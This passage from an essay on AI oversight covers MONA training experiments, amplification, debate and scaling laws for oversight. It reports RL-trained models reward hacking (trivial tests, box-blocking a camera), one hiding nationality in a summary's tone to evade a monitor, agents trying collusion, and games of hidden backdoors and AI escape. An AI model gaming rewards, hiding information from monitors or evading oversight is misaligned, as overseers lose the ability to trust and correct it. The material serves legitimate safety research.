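They also prove that steps approved one at a time can add up to a good long plan, at least under ideal conditions. Suppose the overseer's approval of each step equals the total reward that some expert would go on to collect if she took over from there. Then an agent that always takes the step with the highest approval does at least as well as the expert. Replacing the expert's first move with the highest-rated one and letting her finish the task can't lower the expected total. Neither can replacing her second move in the same way, and so on to the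 end. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. But the proof assumes that the approval is exactly right and that the reward measures what people want, and the overseer of a superhuman system can't count on either.

The following example and its numbers are invented to show how the two methods differ. An AI system has to write tests for a program and then write the program, and its final reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. It can write weak tests that any program would pass, or thorough tests that are harder to pass. The only reward it gets for the tests themselves is the overseer's approval.

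| First step | Final reward | Overseer's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Feeble tests | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Thorough tests | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to write feeble tests, because they lead to a score of 1.0 and thorough tests lead to only 0.7. Under MONA, the system learns to write thorough tests, because the overseer rates them 0.9 and feeble ones 0.2. She doesn't have to notice that feeble tests are the first half of a cheat. Her ratings don't have to be accurate, as long as they put the options in the right order. If she had given 0.5 to the feeble tests and 0.6 to the thorough ones, the system would still have learned to write thorough tests.

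A third option is for the system to write a small program that tries thousands of random inputs and checks each answer for mistakes, instead of writing tests one by one. This leads to excellent code and a final reward of 1.0, but the overseer has never seen it done and approves it at only 0.4. A system trained with MONA therefore chooses the thorough tests and loses 0.3 of the possible reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't reliably recover that loss, because it scores the program and the feeble tests equally, at 1.0. For MONA to favor the program, the overseer's approval would have to rise above 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues allow the system to explain its idea before she rates it, but they warn that this also gives it more opportunity to persuade her to approve a bad idea.

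### What happened in the experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three settings in which cheating takes more than one step. In the two that used language models, they gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards for each step, so the only difference was whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

One setting closely resembles the invented example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. Another copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but was not told to consider how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward was the share of tests the solution passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it that it was a bad programmer to leave room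 for improvement during training.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating blatantly. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a "solution" that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward, but its programs did better on good tests that the models never saw.

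Filan asked why MONA had worked here. A trivial test is perfectly correct, so a rater that judged only correctness would give it full marks, and MONA would not discourage the model from writing it. Lindner thought the rater had probably favoured more comprehensive tests without being told to. He and his colleagues hadn't tried a version that rewarded correctness alone. He defended the rater as a fair stand-in for a person who can't judge tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones strange. This seems reasonable, but it means the overseer must at least slightly prefer the honest step. If she rates the two equally, the model will do whatever it was already inclined to do.

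The model could also cheat in the second step alone, by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Lindner said this sometimes happened, though more often under ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage it.

In another setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that accepting applicants whose income exceeded their expenses gave the "right" answer 70% of the time, but accepting every Welsh applicant and rejecting every English one gave it every time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

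MONA reached roughly that ceiling. Ordinary reinforcement learning went above it, which should have been impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, MONA's score didn't fall sharply, but the score of the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did. That model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English.

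An accident suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. This does not undermine the comparison between the two methods. But the setting tests MONA's short-sightedness much better than it tests approval, because the rater looked for one forbidden topic and did not judge whether a summary would be useful for the decision. Lindner told Filan that the summaries were useful anyway because the applications were short and the model could repeat nearly everything in them. He expects MONA to do worse with long applications and a limit on summary length.

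The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid on which a simple agent has up to 50 moves to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, so the highest-scoring strategy is to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. To provide the approval, the researchers calculated in advance how well an agent that only ever pushes in one box would score from each position.

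In this experiment, the researchers varied how far ahead the training looked, from one move (which is MONA) to all 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). An agent trained to look one move ahead behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, agents began to cheat by blocking the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the most short-sighted agents often failed at the task, but agents that looked somewhat further ahead could compensate for the errors without discovering the cheat. Lindner put this safe range at roughly five to fifteen moves and said he was surprised by how little the errors hurt. He acknowledged, though, that random errors are a mild test. People's errors tend to be systematic, and nobody has shown that they never favour the first move of a cheat.

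Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final figures from Google DeepMind's released data for a neural-network version of the agent. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it cheated 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and the training removed the habit. So MONA doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering how to cheat.

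They also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to collude over who would win each one. The agents tried various ways of colluding, including hiding their spending limits in the size of their opening bids, but always went back to bidding normally, which is also how they bid under MONA. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

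These results are encouraging, but the experiments were quite artificial. The language models took only two steps, and Lindner told Filan that nobody would really build a coding agent this way. The long tasks were on a tiny grid, where the approval came from an agent that already had the right answer.

Heath tried to remove that last advantage. He trained simple classifiers to predict whether a move was intended behaviour or cheating, and used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. In his best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most versions once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. His result leaves open whether learned approval would become useful with more training, and whether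 it would stay safe if it did.

### Rating steps without watching what follows

Feedback on each step doesn't prevent this kind of cheating if the system still learns from the total reward. In the test-writing and loan experiments, systems trained with ordinary reinforcement learning received feedback on every step and still cheated.

Developers have good reasons unrelated to safety for rating individual steps, so reading *The Horizon Gap* (2026) as support for MONA would be a mistake.

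According to the survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer. That is why so many researchers now look for ways to judge individual steps. But as Lindner told Filan, people who reward individual steps today typically still train the system to maximise the sum of those rewards. Ordinary chatbot training is closer to MONA, since people usually rate one response at a time.

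The overseer can also reintroduce long-term incentives by basing her approval on a step's later results. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate model, which they had stopped training, decide on the loan from each summary, and they used its score as the approval for the summary. MONA still treated each step separately, but the model writing the summaries cheated again. It learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because that influenced the decision and so raised the approval.

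They therefore order the ways an overseer could decide whether to approve a step by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest is for her to ask whether the step would help her if she had to finish the job herself. This excludes any plan that she couldn't carry out, so they expect it will often be better for her to predict how useful the step will be if the AI system carries on, without watching it do so. She could depend more on outcomes by simulating the rest of the task and rating the step by the result. She depends on them most if she waits to see what happens and bases her approval on that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

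In an intermediate case, the overseer relies on a better forecaster's predictions. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market in which traders bet on how each loan decision will score. The traders might notice the hidden clue about nationality and correctly bet on a high score, leading the overseer to approve a cheat that nobody had told her about. This complicates Christiano's proposal, in which AI assistants help the overseer judge. Assistants make her a better overseer when they help her understand why a step will work, but if they tell her only that it will work, she may reward something she would otherwise have rejected.

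A developer must decide how much work counts as one step. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the system couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up something that people couldn't undo. For instance, a developer might let an agent work for an hour and rate its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and rating the result. Longer steps generally make the agent more capable and give it more room to cheat, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends up with a total reward of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. Because of cases like this, Farquhar and colleagues couldn't prove that a shorter horizon always makes an agent safer.

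### Steps whose merit the overseer cannot see

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have seen its point in time.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks that the move is a poor example. Lee thought hard about it when he came back to the board, and the commentators found it unusual but not foolish. Some of the openings that Go programs have discovered are better examples, since they look bad until people have played them out for perhaps ten moves. Even ten moves is a short stretch in a game of about 200, and a team of experts with time to look ahead might well approve of these openings. Filan suggested training a Go program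 on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses its overseer. This would be very informative because everyone agrees on what counts as winning in Go, so any shortfall would directly measure how much playing strength is lost by using MONA.

Developers who train only on an overseer's opinion of each step will give up the most where outcomes are easy to score. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a fairly small open model that reached the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a test of agents that carry out tasks in apps, after training on just 90 tasks with rewards only for final results. The researchers limit their claim to well-defined domains. Developers give up less in a task such as running a company well for ten years, where no score for the outcome is both available in time and trustworthy. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA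 on the AI systems of the day, whose mistakes people could still mostly detect and correct. They meant it for systems whose strategies people can't follow.

### Plans that only look good

An overseer can also approve steps they should reject. Carlsmith notes that if a system can persuade its user to reward plans that won't work, she gets plans that look good but fail, which is bad but very different from plans designed to seize power. That is somewhat reassuring if the worst outcome is that she doesn't make her billion dollars, but less so if she approves a plan that makes the money in a way she would have condemned.

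Filan raised this possibility with an example he attributes to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An AI system is writing a book, and its overseer reads the first paragraph and predicts that the book will sell well. She doesn't realise that it will be propaganda for AI. She approves of the paragraph, so training reinforces the first step of a long plan that she would have hated, even though the system learns only from her immediate rating.

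Filan concluded that an overseer is safe if she doesn't foresee the high reward, because then she has no reason to approve of the step that sets it up. She is also safe if she foresees both the reward and the bad way of getting it. The risk arises when she foresees the reward but not what is wrong with it. Lindner agreed but thought this would be rare, because he couldn't think of many realistic stories in which someone predicts the future that well but misses how it comes about.

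Filan gave an example in which the system proposes to set up a company, hire a person or write a program, and to give it a goal that the overseer likes. The overseer can correctly predict that it will pursue the goal effectively, but not how. A rule against approving such proposals would be hard to apply, because so many ordinary steps involve giving someone else a goal. Lindner replied that the overseer would in effect be approving in advance anything that achieves the goal, so her approval would again depend on the outcome. He called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal, and said that he and his colleagues had no general answer to it.

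## Using assistants to improve the judgement of the person in charge

Act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, so a plan that people carry out with them will be about as wise as the person who approves the steps. The bakery owner can probably tell what will help her open a second shop. It is much less obvious that anyone could judge the steps a far more capable AI system proposes for, say, rebuilding a country's power grid.

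On Arbital, Christiano gives three reasons why users can keep up with their AI systems. They can use every technology they have, including other act-based agents. They only need to stay "within striking distance" of the AI systems, so they can take days over a decision. And they can delegate the judging to people they trust, such as a technology company's engineers, as they already do. Christiano thought that people and AI systems growing more capable together might be the most common hopeful vision of the long-term future of AI, but that few people had thought seriously about what it would look like or how to achieve it.

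Help from other assistants matters most, because people can spend days on only a few decisions, and delegating a decision helps only if somebody is able to make it. Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether genies rely on the human ability to find short-term strategies that achieve long-term value. Christiano pointed out that "human ability" had to mean the ability of humans working with other genies. He called this a key fact and didn't think it should be controversial. But it helps his case only if assistants make people better judges, which researchers have begun to test.

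### Amplification, step by step

Christiano calls the process of turning a weak decision-maker into a stronger one "amplification". In *Capability amplification* (2019), he imagines a person with twenty seconds to say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. Her assistant doesn't know the answer, but it can tell her how people measure solubility, that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt, and that it dissolves 2 kilograms of sugar. She replies that sugar is about six times as soluble, which the assistant could not have told her if asked directly.

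A planning question works the same way. Suppose the head of a furniture firm must decide whether to build a $40 million factory, and her assistants can handle only small questions. She splits the decision into parts: how many more tables the firm could sell each year, how much it would earn on each, what could delay construction, and what else it could do with the money. She gives each part to a copy of the assistant and asks further questions where an answer looks doubtful. The copies answer that the firm could sell 50,000 more tables a year and earn $100 on each, that permits could delay construction by two years, and that the firm could cheaply lease an empty factory nearby. She combines these answers and finds that the new factory would earn $5 million a year and take eight years to pay for itself, or ten with the delay, so she decides to lease.

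Developers then train a new assistant on many decisions like this one, until it can answer in seconds what took her and the old assistants a day. She can now ask it "Should we build this factory?" as a single question. With several copies of it, she can work on a larger question, such as which countries the firm should expand into over the next fifteen years. The developers train another assistant on those answers, and the process repeats.

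In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human answering questions with access to a model M. In the simplest version, developers train M to imitate Amp(M). As M improves, so does the human who consults it, which gives M something better to imitate, and the loop repeats. If the training were perfect and went on forever, M would answer as an enormous tree of people would, each consulting others about parts of the question. The method is limited to what such a tree could work out, and its safety depends heavily on who those people are and how they reason.

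The training step reduces the work involved. If each question splits into five parts and each part into five more, ten levels of splitting produce nearly ten million small questions. With training between the levels, the head of the firm has to ask only five questions each time. Christiano gave Yudkowsky much the same reason for having AI systems predict most human decisions instead of asking people to make them. If people need AI advice to decide something, and the systems giving the advice need human decisions too, the human effort can grow exponentially. But a trained assistant only predicts what the careful process would have concluded, and its mistakes can end up in the next assistant's training.

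### How errors accumulate

Suppose the factory decision rests on a hundred judgements, each 99% reliable, with independent errors. The chance that all hundred are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Now suppose that three assistants check each judgement separately and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

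Three times as much checking makes each judgement about 99.97% reliable, which gives a 97% chance that all hundred are right.

(This treats every judgement as essential, and in practice many aren't. If the estimate of timber prices is slightly off, leasing may still be the right decision.)

The gain depends on the checkers making different mistakes. If they share a tenth of their errors, because of a common misconception, the chance that all hundred judgements are right falls from 97% to about 88%. If they share half their errors, it falls to about 60%, and if they share all of them, it is 37% again. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they will probably share many of their errors.

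People can also come to share errors if they take advice from the same assistant. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a scientific paper with the help of the same AI-written critique. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are very weak evidence, and the critique may have been sound. But if it had contained a mistake, a vote among those four people would probably not have corrected it.

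Deliberate deception is worse, because a deceiver chooses where its errors fall. The 99% reliability figure describes how checkers do on ordinary questions. An AI system with its own reasons for wanting the factory built could look for the judgement the checkers are worst at and put its falsehood there. If the checkers were copies of that system, all three might vouch for the falsehood. The head of the firm would see a hundred unanimous verdicts, but she couldn't use the calculation above to decide whether to believe them.

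### Whether AI help makes people better judges

The early results were encouraging. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) recounts an experiment in which AI-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries than they found unaided. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone.

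Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman's data in *Confirmation bias* and reached a less hopeful explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the team's success may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. This works only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

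Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People could question an OpenAI chatbot, which they knew to be right most of the time. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. People got 55% right before talking to it and 71% afterwards. They would have got 75% if they had always accepted its direct answers.

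Half of the participants had first read the chatbot's arguments for each of the two answers. They did better than the others on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but not significantly better overall. The arguments had made them more sceptical of the chatbot, which is a disadvantage when the chatbot is right three times out of four. Telling people about a £6 bonus for good questioning didn't help either.

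In 72 conversations, the person ended up with the right answer even though the chatbot's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the chatbot had happened to support the right answer during the conversation.

In a second experiment, people could search the web to check long answers from GPT-4. Half of them also got GPT-4's advice on how to check its claims, but the advice made no overall difference. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

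Evidence from other studies is mixed. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, although the difference disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. The pair tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The people in Christiano's plan will increasingly be working with AI that is better than they are.

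The overseers' judgement still has value. All these experiments used an AI system that was mostly right and wasn't trying to mislead anybody, and a person who interferes with such a system can easily do more harm than good. An overseer is there mainly for the cases where the system can't be trusted. But if checking the system does four percentage points worse than simply obeying it, people will be tempted to stop checking.

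People may be better at criticising an AI system's work than at doing the same task themselves. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), an AI model correctly answered 46% of a set of mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. People did worse when they answered the questions themselves, but they reached 53% when they critiqued the AI's answers and 56% when they critiqued the AI's own critiques of answers. The gains over the AI model are small, and the model itself was small, but the results give some support to amplification.

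AAAI-26, a large AI conference, tried out AI-written reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents valued the reviews for finding technical mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked, but complained that the AI nitpicked and sometimes misread the papers.

### Letting AI systems argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that telling the truth is the easier way to win, because the opponent has an incentive to expose a lie.

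*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments in three turns of at most 100 words each. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or merely supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

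Reading a debate between two AI systems raised the judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Other judges could question a single capable AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest, and their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The debates seem to have helped because a second AI system argued against the first.

Still, a coin toss would have scored 50%. Combining several judges' verdicts worked better. The accuracy of a majority vote rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, and that of a vote weighted by confidence rose from 46% to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63% before, 62% after). Judges who said they were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, so an overseer could act only on confident verdicts, but she would have to set aside nearly three-quarters of all verdicts.

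If a plan rested on ten essential judgements, each 65% reliable, all ten would be right about 1% of the time. That figure is too pessimistic for real plans, because the researchers picked subjects that few people know about and made sure many judges started out wrong. Still, the best result for human judges is far below the 99% in the factory calculation.

Amplification gives most of the judging to AI systems, so how well they judge matters even more. Debate had an inconsistent effect on their accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

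Carro and colleagues also tested panels of seven AI judges, after giving some a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 17% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 9% of the time, so discussion tended to spread mistakes. In panels of different models from several companies, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 11% of the time and corrected a wrong one 28% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. These results are another example of the problem of shared errors, and they suggest that an overseer should get second opinions from unrelated models.

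In all these experiments, the debaters were already-trained models following instructions. In the long run, developers would train the debaters through debate, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. Carro and colleagues mention two studies from 2026 that tried this. Kenton and colleagues found that it led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that it improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

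### Overseeing a much stronger system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how large a gap in ability oversight can bridge. They treat it as a contest between an overseer, the "Guard", and a more capable system trying to get past it, the "Houdini". Each has an Elo rating, the kind of rating that chess players have. If the Guard's rating in a particular game is G and the Houdini's is H, then

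P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with a rating 400 points lower wins 1 time in 11, or about 9%.

The overseer can try to do better by working in stages, as amplification does. A trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees one that is stronger still. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

In an invented game where catching a cheat is easier than cheating, the overseer (the Guard) has a 400-point advantage over a deceiver (the Houdini) of equal general ability. Against a Houdini that is 400 points more able, the Guard wins 50% of the time. If an intermediate system is added halfway between them, the Guard at each of the two stages is effectively 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so both stages succeed 58% of the time. With four stages, the overall success rate falls to 52% because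 there are more chances to fail. If the Guard had no initial advantage, a single stage would succeed 9% of the time and two stages 6%. Working in stages therefore helps only if the overseer's task is easier than the deceiver's.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four such games against each other. They used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, with the best number of stages for each game.

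| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who guessed would also be right half the time.

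These are poor odds, and they get worse as the gap widens. But they come from simple games in which researchers told models to play the deceiver. In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote more working backdoors but didn't hide them any better. Multiplying the odds for each stage also assumes that the stages are independent, and the researchers warn that errors at one stage could make errors at another more or less likely. The comparison between games is probably the most useful result. In Debate, greater capability helped Guards but not Houdinis, so an overseer may be able to improve her chances a good deal by choosing how the contest works.

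### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest debater can lose to an argument it recognises as wrong. In the form of debate that scales best, one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other picks a part to attack, and they repeat this until the disagreement is small enough for a person to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two systems arguing over a large software change. They might narrow their disagreement to which version of a library the company is running, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

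Debate fails if the dishonest debater can hide the flaw in its argument from everybody, including itself. Suppose it claims that an enormous number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of these claims is false. But nobody knows a quick way to find the factors of such a number (some widely used encryption depends on this), so the honest debater can only guess which range to attack, and will usually guess wrong. A board of directors may be in the same position if every member suspects that a proposed factory is a mistake but nobody can find the flaw in the 300-page case for it.

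Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the honest debater put a probability on each part of a claim instead of finding the flaw. The other debater has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If there are ten ranges and neither debater has a clue which one contains the factor, the honest debater gives each a 10% chance. Whichever range its opponent picks probably contains no factor, so the 10% estimate was off by only 10 percentage points, and the opponent gets very little reward. The researchers prove that an honest debater can do this without much more computing power than its opponent, provided that each claim splits into only a few parts.

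However, some sound arguments also lose. A truthful debater can count on winning only if its argument is "stable", meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ.

Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. If a plan needs all of its hundred judgements to be right, a 1% doubt about each can add up to near-certain failure, so ρ is 100. The method favours decisions supported by much overlapping evidence, and it will lead to rejecting a good factory if the case for it rests on a long chain of judgements that must all be right.

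That seems the right way to err if the alternative is being fooled. But the result is purely theoretical, and a July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

### Plans that do not come apart

All this assumes that people can divide a hard question into easier ones. Christiano himself gave an example where that looks very difficult. Suppose a group of people has to write a good textbook on general relativity, but each of them works for only one day and none has ever studied calculus. Nobody can learn the theory in a day, so the understanding would somehow have to be spread across thousands of people, who would still have to write sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano said only that "this sounds like a hard problem."

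According to Hubinger, amplification will fall short of other kinds of AI if solving the most valuable problems takes flashes of intuition that a tree of people can't reproduce. Some business plans may depend on this kind of intuition. The head of the furniture firm can have her assistants check land prices and permit times, but the case for the factory may rest on someone's sense that people are about to start furnishing their homes quite differently. If she splits that hunch into questions about rents, birth rates and fashion, she may lose whatever made it convincing.

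One answer is that people have already learned to divide problems that once looked indivisible. Christiano notes that mathematical proof turns a hard problem into a long series of simple steps, and there may be more general methods like it. Hubinger adds that the people involved can be specially trained. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Rohin Shah was fairly optimistic that a human who thought for long enough could reach what we would now call superhuman performance, but he pointed out that amplification needs this to work in one particular structured way.

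The relativity example is also harsher than ordinary life because everyone in it has to stop after a day. The head of a firm can spend years learning her business, with assistants as tutors, and bring that understanding to every question she splits into parts. The objection is therefore strongest against a fully automated version, in which short-lived copies do nearly all the thinking, and weaker against a person who uses assistants throughout her career. But she learns at a human pace, and if her assistants improve much faster, she will increasingly have to approve things because the checking procedure endorsed them. Christiano acknowledged that amplification might turn out to be the original problem in another form.

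### Deferring to AI systems instead

An alternative is for people to stop trying to keep up with AI systems and defer to them instead. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers how people might let AI systems make strategic decisions, manage the dangers from other AI projects and do nearly all the work of building their own successors. Redwood expects that refusing to defer will become steadily less competitive, and that people won't be able to control sufficiently capable systems anyway. The systems would still answer to a human group or institution, and people would keep the decisions that depend most on values, such as how to govern the Earth in the long run.

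Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues would have done better by deferring to the chatbot, which makes deference attractive. But a chatbot is easy to score on questions with known answers, whereas the systems Redwood has in mind would have to do good work on open-ended questions that nobody can check and where the world gives little or no feedback. They would need wisdom as well as good intentions. Developers could test them only on other, easier tasks and would then have to rely on good behaviour carrying over.

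Redwood Research hopes that the first such systems won't need to be perfect. If they are good enough, they would make their successors more aligned and wiser as well as more capable, and each generation would be safer to trust than the last. This resembles Christiano's crater and his bootstrapping, except that AI systems do the improving and the judging. The essay tentatively puts the chance that AI systems given a good start would manage the remaining risks at over 90%, even with only about a month's lead over rivals. It is much less confident about getting that good start, and warns that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks".

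To lower those risks, it recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, roughly at the level of the best human experts. These systems would be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, and could still work perhaps thirty times as fast as people. People could also defer on some tasks before others, and keep making the strategic decisions until they had AI systems they could trust to make them.

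Amplification and deference fail in different ways. An overseer who checks everything may reject good plans or approve bad ones she has misunderstood, but she can still notice when things go wrong, whereas someone who has deferred completely cannot. Redwood Research says that avoiding systems that secretly scheme against people is a large part of the difficulty, but the rest of its essay mostly assumes that developers have dealt with this separately.

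## Human planners with assistants compared with AI systems that plan alone

Redwood Research expects that people who refuse to defer to AI systems will lose ground to people who defer. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (November 2022) that people may be able to keep making the big decisions without falling behind.

Discussions of AI taking control often picture a match between humans and machines, like a game of chess that the cleverer side wins. Barak and Edelman think this is the wrong match to picture. By the time an AI system can plan over years, people will have AI tools of their own that write software, predict how proteins fold and look for security flaws. The fair comparison is therefore between people aided by "short-term" AI and an AI system that makes its own long-term plans, perhaps with the same tools.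 Barak and Edelman doubt that the AI system would have a significant advantage. If they are right, the fourth premise behind Christiano's suggestion holds, at least for the quality of plans. (A contest over resources is another matter.)

### The adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it takes planning on roughly the scale of taking over the world, in time, complexity and the number of people involved. Raising a company's value over the next decade is long-term. Winning a game of chess is short-term, and so is designing a cheap bridge that can carry a certain amount of traffic, because somebody can judge the result on its own merits. Christiano uses "short-term" slightly differently, to describe the user's preference rather than the machine's goal. The two usages overlap because a system that only tries to produce good bridge designs leaves people to decide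 where the road should go.

Barak and Edelman compare the two kinds of AI by imagining two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI.

In the first firm, the AI adviser simulates the results of different decisions and may suggest one, explaining how it would improve something the chief executive can measure. For example, selling a product at a loss would win market share. She makes the decision and looks at the results. In the second firm, the AI is the chief executive, and it picks a long-run strategy that nobody can summarize. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has an answer to every line of replies. The only full explanation may be an enormous tree of moves. The strategy works only if the firm sticks to it, so the owners have to trust it blindly.

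Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because real life is too unpredictable for plans with so many branches. They also doubt that a sensible board would trust a machine this far, since people disagree about which human chief executives are good. They can't rule out an AI chief executive with superhuman intuition for business, but they see no sign of one in AI's successes so far.

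They argue that AI can take control from people only if two hypotheses are true. Hypothesis 1, which they accept for the sake of argument, is that somebody will build a powerful AI system with long-term goals. Hypothesis 2 is that in several key domains *only* AI systems with long-term goals will be powerful, so a company or country using only AI with short-term goals would be at a severe disadvantage. If Hypothesis 2 is false, a hostile AI system might be able to defeat humanity as it is today, but not humanity with the tools it will have by the time such a system exists.

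Readers of the essay thought that AI systems with long-term goals could win without a large advantage. One imagined that nearly everyone adopts such systems even though they are only slightly more powerful, as if they had about 50% more computing power. Another pointed out that an AI system needs to find only one strategy that people can't match, whereas the essay's title implies that there are none.

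Christiano replied to the essay on the forum LessWrong. He agreed that AI systems will probably have their greatest advantage over people in short, well-defined decisions, and he gave little weight to stories in which a machine outwits humanity with extremely deep plans. His main objection was that systems might acquire long-term goals in training even if nobody wanted them to. He was also unsure how well the adviser would work.

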